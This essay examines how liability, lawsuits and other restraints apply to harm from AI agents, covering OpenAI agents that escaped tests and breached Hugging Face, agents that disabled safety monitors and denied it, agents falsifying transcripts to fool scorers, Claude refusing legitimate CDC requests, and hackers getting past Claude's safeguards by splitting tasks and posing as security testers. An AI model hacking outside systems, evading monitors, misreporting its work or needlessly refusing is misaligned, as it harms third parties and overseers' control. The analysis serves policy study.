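The alert on 19 July was about agents targeting OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's self-interest helped expose that attack, but too late to prevent it.

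Poor communication inside OpenAI also delayed the discovery. Staff knew about the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand its importance. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a test.

A monitor might have caught the agents in time. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of the models in many training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since studied the attack and knows what the monitor should look for.

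Customers had better protection than outsiders did. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software to the test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Such safeguards change what the model does, which is a good reason to leave them out of a test of raw capability, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches. Leaving out the monitor saved OpenAI some computing power and staff attention, while much of the risk fell on other companies. This may have been an oversight rather than a calculation, but a lab that expected to pay for the harm would have had more reason to notice that the monitor was missing.

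### Incidents at other labs

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's Claude models had breached the systems of three companies since April, and that a Meta model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Anadolu Agency reports that the Claude breaches also happened during tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta blamed Irregular, the outside firm that ran its test, for accidentally giving the model internet access.

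In two lawsuits from November 2026, four non-profits allege several further cases in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, and the state of California alleges others in a suit against OpenAI.

| Incident | Developer | Where it arose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Evaluation | Reports by OpenAI and METR |
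| Breaches of three companies, from April | Anthropic | Evaluation | The company's disclosure |
| Breach of another company | Meta | Evaluation by an outside firm | The company's disclosure |
| Access to non-public Australian government data, June | OpenAI | Development or testing, according to California | Allegation |
| Unauthorised use of an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI | Training | Allegation |
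| False report to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Unclear | Allegation |
| Access to Georgia vote counts behind a paywall | Anthropic | Unclear | Allegation |

The non-profits describe the Australian target as a government healthcare database. They also allege that agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico. In October, OpenAI reported that two agents on internal coding jobs had disabled or weakened safety monitors and that one agent had then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

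The three breaches that the companies themselves disclosed all arose in evaluations, where no customer could complain or leave. But in a hacking test the model is told to hack, often with its safeguards off, and staff are likely to examine the results closely. Similar conduct in a customer's account could be rarer or harder to see. The Philadelphia and Georgia cases would be more informative if their settings were known. If the false police report came from a customer's agent, both the customer and Anthropic could face pressure from liability and lost business.

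### Who has sued

Hugging Face did not sue. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). He later said he had no plans to sue, but he worried about cyberattacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, which may have made a lawsuit less attractive, but this is a guess.

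Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* on 30 September that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic was warning at the time that liability for autonomous AI was still legally unsettled.

A coalition of 15 states had earlier demanded that OpenAI explain the breach, according to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy, as City & State PA (2026) reported in August.

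The non-profits' lawsuit is much broader. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, and they quote the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. They ask for a court order and no money. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. General fear of a future disaster would not be enough, so the plaintiffs will need to identify a loss of their own.

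California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face that requirement. On 16 November he sued the company OpenAI Group and its linked non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes his two claims. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or many people.

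Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting only 27 such incidents. The higher figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Bonta also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

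OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. In his statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said that it would continue to work with Bonta's office. His point about other labs has some support, since Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

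OpenAI and California agree on many of the facts. OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face, that its monitoring did not cover the test and that it responded too slowly to early signs. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the law and whether OpenAI deceived the public. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either of California's claims.

### What a claimant would have to prove

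The most obvious law for a hacking victim to sue under is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The victim must prove intent, and The Indian Express, citing several law firms, reports that no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. A claimant could argue that OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents were breaking into systems and restarted the tests anyway. But risking a break-in somewhere is different from intending the agents to break into Hugging Face.

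On 5 August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the same act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' private Amazon accounts. The ruling offers little help here because Perplexity's agents were acting for human users, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face.

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the lab could have foreseen the harm, but not that it intended it. OpenAI might reply that nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together through a software service, and that the agents exploited weaknesses nobody knew about. This is harder to argue because its staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access weeks before. OpenAI also concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which would help a claimant more than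 the "could" in its technical report, published the same day.

Each incident also makes it easier to prove that later ones were foreseeable. A lab whose agents escape in 2027 could hardly argue otherwise after the disclosures of 2026. The early cases may therefore matter more for what they establish about reasonable care than for the damages they produce.

A California law, Assembly Bill 316, also prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by blaming the technology itself. The company can still argue that others share the responsibility. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on credentials that users had left exposed online and on flaws in Hugging Face's own software. In Meta's case, the developer and the outside tester might blame each other.

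Damage may be the hardest part of a negligence claim. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace credentials, but it reported no wider effect on its customers' models and datasets. The owner of the application at Modal may have lost even less. The limits on negligence claims for purely financial losses could also apply, and a victim could spend more on lawyers than it could recover.

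Courts, insurers and the lab's own reviewers all depend on logs as the main record of what an agent did, but agents could falsify them. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

### What California could win

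California can avoid some of these obstacles. Its nuisance claim concerns the risk that unsafe testing creates, so the state does not have to show that it lost money itself. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

The penalties could be tiny. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counts each of 80 incidents once and holds both defendants responsible, the total is

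80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

METR estimates that it used about the same amount in free credits from OpenAI during its investigation. The total would rise if the court counted violations differently. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation, the violations in that attack would add up to $3.5 million. A total of $1 billion would require 200,000 violations, which seems possible only if the court counted something like each customer who saw a misleading statement.

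Penalties for near misses matter most when a disaster would exceed the lab's assets and, as the first section showed, its insurance. If a lab could pay for any disaster its agents caused, the threat of that bill would make it careful even if the penalty for a near miss were small. As an invented example, suppose that 999 escapes in 1,000 cost outsiders $1 million each, and one causes a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is about $101 million per escape. A lab with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that in a disaster, so it can expect to pay only about $21 million per escape, even if victims sue successfully every time. The other $80 million falls on outsiders. A penalty for every escape could close this gap, but it would have to be about $80 million, while California's demand comes to $5,000 per incident.

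An injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI works, could cost the company far more than the $400,000 penalty. California wants to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If such an order delayed a product that brings in $10 million a day by one day, that would cost OpenAI 25 times the penalty.

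OpenAI says it has already made many of these changes. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it is building more isolated test environments. But a company can relax its own rules when a rival gets ahead, whereas it would need a court's permission to relax a court order and could be punished for disobeying it.

California is also seeking disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The sum could be large, since OpenAI's tests and research contribute to the products it sells. But the state would have to connect particular revenue to unsafe testing or misleading statements, which could be difficult because OpenAI never sold the model that caused most of the damage.

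The lawsuit could also harm safety. OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it, and penalties for accidents in testing might lead labs to test less and disclose less. The figure of 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told investigators, and some of the best evidence about the July attack comes from OpenAI's published reports. METR acknowledges that a harsh report of its own could similarly discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. An order to run the tests more securely would partly avoid this problem, because it would not make OpenAI pay more for each incident it reported.

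### Why OpenAI paused its training

By the time California sued, OpenAI had already accepted considerable costs. It had shut down the model family involved by 23 July, although it found one more copy still running six days later. In August it announced the two-week training pause described in the previous section, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but delaying its main research programme probably cost it more than the $400,000 in penalties.

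OpenAI said it paused because of the attack and, separately, because of Astra's capabilities. No court had ordered it to stop, and the first report of a lawsuit came weeks later, so lawsuits did not force the decision. But OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible before regulators and judges became involved, and the 15 states had also demanded answers by the end of August.

On 5 July, OpenAI learned that agents had taken control of an important internal service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its tests two days later. It paused for weeks only after the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that harm to an outsider, or the publicity that followed, influenced OpenAI more than the earlier damage to its own systems. But by 19 July the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a much more serious breach than the earlier one, so OpenAI might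 have paused for longer out of self-interest alone.

The new safeguards seem to have improved detection more than prevention. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped again and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, rather than the twelve days it took in July, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before a person intervened. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was of that kind, and if California's account is right, OpenAI broke its own rule less than a month after announcing it.

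## What restrains governments and armed forces that cannot easily be sued?

California could sue OpenAI over its agents, but a civilian harmed by an AI system that the US armed forces operate would struggle to take the government to court. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The United States consents to many lawsuits, but not to those over most of what its forces do in war.

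Customers and insurance hardly restrain governments and armed forces either. An army has no paying customers to lose, and governments usually cover their own losses instead of buying insurance. Voters can remove a government, but secrecy often keeps them from learning how a weapon performed. So *k*, the share of harm that falls on whoever deploys the system, is close to zero for most harm to outsiders.

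### Suing the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States when a federal employee's negligence injures them. A pedestrian hit by an army truck in Ohio, for example, can usually bring a claim. A victim of military AI would face several limits on that right. The first three below are in the Act itself, and the Supreme Court added the last in *Feres v. United States* (1950).

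| Limit | What it blocks | Possible case involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary-function exception | Claims over official choices that involve policy | The decision to buy a drone that needs no operator |
| Combatant-activities exception | Claims arising from combat in wartime | A strike on the wrong house |
| Foreign-country exception | Claims arising abroad | Almost any harm outside the United States |
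| *Feres* | Claims by service members for injuries incident to their service | A soldier hit by a drone from their own side |

Whether the first exception applies depends partly on how officials write their own rules. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and, if so, whether that choice involved policy. Suppose an AI-controlled vehicle injures a visitor to an army base in Texas. If a binding rule required a person to watch the vehicle at all times and nobody did, the exception does not apply, because the rule left no choice. If the rule asked only for "appropriate" supervision, it is harder to break, and the government can argue that it made a policy judgment, so the visitor has a harder time suing.

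Congress lets the Pentagon make voluntary payments to civilians harmed in its operations, but a court can't order them.

Regulation that applies before any harm occurs can have a similar gap. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. If a police force later uses a military surveillance system for ordinary law enforcement, its purpose is no longer exclusively military, so the Act applies to that use. But a drone that only soldiers use falls outside the Act's rules on risk management and human oversight, however dangerous it is.

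### Suing the contractor

A victim who can't sue the government may try the company that supplied the system. The main obstacle is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case brought after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court protected manufacturers from such claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

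Lower courts then went much further. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who alleged abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison sued the American companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected their state-law claims. It held that nobody could bring such claims in wartime over the work of a contractor integrated into combat activities under military command. Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, adopted the same rule and applied it even to a contractor that had allegedly broken its military instructions.

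The US Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, an army specialist, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man, who built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. *Feres* kept Hencely from suing the government, but the Court allowed his claim against Fluor to continue because the military had not ordered or authorised the company's alleged negligence.

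The majority pointed out that courts have long heard some claims about war. In 1804 the Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders, because the orders exceeded the president's authority. Officers rarely face that risk today, since a 1988 law generally makes the government the defendant in place of its employees.

Justice Alito warned in his dissent that a jury might have to judge the military's wartime policy even though the government is not a defendant, because Fluor planned to blame the military for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. The same could happen with AI. A company that supplied a faulty targeting model would probably argue that officers used it in the wrong conditions or supervised it too little.

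In another Abu Ghraib case, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, three Iraqis sued in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law. The defendant was the company that supplied interrogators. In November 2024 a jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 (Common Dreams, *US Appeals Court Upholds Verdict Against Contractor Liable for Abu Ghraib Torture*). The Supreme Court then ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts cannot create a right to sue under that statute. The appeals court reheard the case and reversed the $42 million verdict on 28 August (Lyskawa 2026, *4th Circ. Reverses $42M Abu Ghraib Verdict Against CACI*). On 30 November the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore it (Common Dreams, *'Correct This Injustice'*).

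The legal position has almost reversed since 2009. The Supreme Court has since rejected the rule under which the *Saleh* plaintiffs lost and narrowed the statute under which the *Al Shimari* plaintiffs won. A victim today has a better chance with an ordinary negligence claim against a contractor that departed from its instructions.

Courts could therefore hold AI suppliers liable for some defects, but probably not for the military's decision to remove the operator. *Boyle* generally does not protect a supplier that sold a stock product or whose contract left the disputed feature open. A general-purpose AI model fits that description fairly well, because the Pentagon might specify what the model should do without specifying how to train it. But if the Pentagon orders the supplier to remove a step in which a person approves each strike, the supplier can say that it did exactly what the government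 asked. The victim would then have to show that a defect caused the harm, and the government might withhold the evidence as a state secret.

*Hencely* may also affect what the government pays. Contractors are likely to reconsider their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). If they charge more for dangerous work, the Pentagon indirectly bears some of the liability. The Pentagon can also promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, which would give the contractor less reason to be careful.

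### Why armed forces want fewer operators

Dropping human review mainly saves a business wages and time, but for a soldier it can determine whether the weapon works at all. An operator steers an ordinary attack drone over a radio link, and an enemy who jams the link can make the drone miss. Software that recognises a target can steer the drone over the last few hundred metres without the link.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and results must vary with the weather, the target and the strength of the jamming. But an army short of drones and pilots would find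 even a much smaller gain hard to refuse.

Armies can sometimes keep human control of drones despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam by radio. The operator keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Armed forces have fewer alternatives to autonomy when they must respond quickly. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre per second, so a ship that detects it 20 km away has roughly 20 seconds to respond. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Its task is narrow because it defends a small area against objects that behave like missiles. An attack drone searching a town for soldiers has to make much harder distinctions.

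### What armed forces already use

The best-documented autonomy in Ukraine covers only parts of a mission. In Bondar's account, AI helped drones navigate, recognise targets and complete their final approach, but Ukraine had not yet fielded fully autonomous weapons on a large scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate small groups of drones. This is substantial autonomy, because the drones worked out among themselves how to carry out the attack, but a person still authorised the strikes.

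Claims that drones have attacked without any human decision are less certain. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker, which had a commercial interest in the claim, told New Scientist that its drones had carried out such attacks on a small scale. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen and killed a person that way.

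The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict but says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A human decision can be a careful check or a quick click. In a hypothetical ten-hour shift, if software proposes 300 targets and one officer approves them, the officer has two minutes for each. It is therefore hard to infer *p*, the chance that review prevents an error, from a statement that humans decide.

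### Rules that do not depend on lawsuits

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, including those that use AI. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a crowded market can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software chose the target.

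It is harder to hold anyone responsible for an honest mistake. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander answers for the crimes of subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a drone can't commit a crime, and to prove a war crime, prosecutors generally have to show intent or something close to it. If a tested weapon confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier for reasons nobody foresaw, perhaps no one is guilty. Repeated errors would change this, because a commander who kept using the weapon would know the risk.

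Enforcement is also weak. Armed forces mostly investigate themselves, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the International Criminal Court, which relies on governments to arrest its suspects.

Before using a weapon, governments can also check whether it would be lawful. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to do this for new weapons. The United States is not a member but carries out such reviews under its own policy. Reviews work best for weapons whose behaviour stays the same after testing. If a supplier replaces the model inside a drone every few months, earlier tests may no longer be a good guide to how the drone will behave.

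The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often read it that way. An officer might exercise the necessary judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and the length of a mission, and then let the weapon select individual targets.

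The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. So the review can be weakest when there is the most pressure to remove the operator. Victims cannot sue to enforce the directive, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A later president can similarly replace presidential memoranda on AI and national security, such as the one of June 2026, with little difficulty.

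Commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Pilots and allied governments will not accept many such accidents, and a commander whose weapons hit friendly aircraft loses both the aircraft and the use of the airspace.

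This self-interest resembles a lab's interest in avoiding damage to its own research. It is strongest when an error kills friendly troops, wastes ammunition or reveals a position. Harming civilians can also hurt an army militarily, by turning a population against it or losing it an ally. But these effects depend on someone noticing the harm and proving who caused it. Some armies also attack civilians on purpose, and a more reliable weapon would only help them do so.

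### Can a supplier refuse?

A company that makes an AI model could restrain an army by refusing some uses of the model. Anthropic tried this in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

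On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to accept by the 27th. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

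The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a private company, should decide how to fight within the law. It also feared Claude might refuse an order during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that forces depend on.

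Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two sides were closer on weapons than their language suggests. In February, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by Fox News said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could put such a limit in a contract.

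Each side has so far won a court ruling. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the procurement law Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here."

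The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that two of the three judges thought this law did not require a hostile motive, only a reasonable fear at the Pentagon that Claude might not do what it needed. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, as in the California case. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

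This ruling may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

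Whichever side wins, the case shows how little a supplier can do through a contract alone. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out about a prohibited use. It also could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. Its limits on use therefore depended mostly on the Pentagon keeping its word.

Training a model to refuse certain tasks would restrain its users without the supplier having to monitor them. But the D.C. Circuit majority treated the possibility of such refusals as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The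 episode shows that trained refusals can stop a government user, but also that they can block legitimate work.

Competition further weakens the effect of one company's refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. In January, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. If all other suppliers accept that clause, the military can replace a company that refuses and still put AI to any lawful use.

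A supplier has more influence if its product is hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his order allowed up to six months to phase it out. The government also kept discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company during the dispute. That gives a leading lab some power to delay, but refusing is expensive. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it declined to suspend the designation in April, but a smaller supplier might not survive such losses.

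There is a good democratic argument against relying on suppliers to restrain the military. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and another company could use the same power to demand something worse. But the argument is stronger when legislatures and courts supervise the military's use of AI, and the immunities described above keep many questions about that use out of court.

### State hackers

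State hackers have a further advantage, because their victims are usually in another country. Foreign governments have immunity in US courts too, with some exceptions. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected a claim by an American in Maryland who alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The exception for injuries in the United States did not apply, because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad.

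The best-known case of state hacking with AI agents involved a group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and named GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a few of them. To get around Claude's safeguards, they divided the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

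Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign, for example to decide when to move from studying a target to attacking it and what data to take. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If an agent performs 995 actions and a person makes five decisions, the agent accounts for 99.5% of the total, but the person may have made every important choice.

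Claude also made things up, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unreliability restrains commanders in the same way, though an army that hits its own aircraft loses far more than a hacker who tries a false password.

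Outside experts doubted how autonomous and how new the campaign was more than whether it happened. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Some complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders verify the attack, and others compared Claude with automated hacking tools that have existed for years. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it argues that defenders need the same AI capabilities.

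Anthropic closed the accounts it had identified and warned the affected organisations. It could do so because the hackers were using its commercial service, which it can monitor for misuse. It could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude in the same way. When hackers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no supplier can notice the attack or close their accounts.

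## Do criminals give AI more freedom than businesses do?

State hackers work for a government that may have diplomatic reasons to hold them back. Criminals don't have even that limit, and liability, insurance and customers hardly restrain them.

A victim has to identify an attacker before suing them. The Gentlemen is a criminal gang that supplies ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (2026) follows a trail of usernames, email addresses and a phone number from the gang's administrator to a man in the Russian city of Izhevsk. The trail suggests that he is the administrator but doesn't prove it. Even proof would do little for an American victim, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. If the attacker has hidden or spent the money, the victim also can't collect on a court judgment.

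No insurer checks how a gang supervises its AI agents, and victims can't switch to a competitor because they never chose to deal with the gang. A ransomware gang does have customers of a kind, the hackers who use its software, called affiliates. One gang, The Gentlemen, lets affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, compared with the usual 80%. Affiliates can leave if the software works badly, but that only pushes the gang to make its attacks more effective.

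### When an attack pays

Let *q* be the chance that an attempted crime succeeds, *G* the attacker's gain if it does, and *c* the cost of an attempt. Let *d* be the chance that the attempt gets the attacker caught, and *F* the penalty, expressed in money. An attempt pays when

*q·G* > *c* + *d·F*.

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much this way in 1968. The formula omits the harm to the victim because the attacker bears none of it.

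Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, each success brings in $20,000, each attempt costs $2, and the risk of punishment is negligible. An attempt then brings in $20 on average, ten times its cost. The attacker has a 37% chance of getting nothing from the first 1,000 attempts, but would have lost only $2,000 and could keep going.

A business could not sell a bookkeeping agent that failed 999 times in 1,000. If each failure cost a customer $100 and the business had to cover it, it would lose almost $100 per run to earn $20. Legitimate businesses do accept very high failure rates when each failure costs them little, as when a drug company screens thousands of compounds to find one that works. Criminals have an advantage because a failed attack costs them little, however much it harms others.

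The result depends heavily on the assumption that *d·F* is negligible. If the attacker counts prison as a $1 million loss, a one-in-50,000 chance of getting caught would add $20 to the cost of each attempt and make it unprofitable. Police could therefore deter mass attacks even if very few attempts led to arrest, provided that the risk of arrest rises with the number of attempts. Victims can also reduce *q* by improving their security. Insurers sometimes require the businesses they cover to do this, so they may restrain criminals indirectly.

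### Prototypes and crimes

Researchers at New York University's engineering school, not criminals, created PromptLock, ransomware that used a language model. The security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. A prototype like this shows that an attack is possible, but not that criminals find it worth the effort. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware that used a language model while running, but described the technique as "still nascent".

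AI can also help criminals prepare an attack without carrying it out itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that several criminals had planned to use a previously unknown software flaw against many targets at once. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. The case is good evidence of what AI can do for criminals, but it provides little evidence of how much they let AI do alone.

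### What criminals have left to agents

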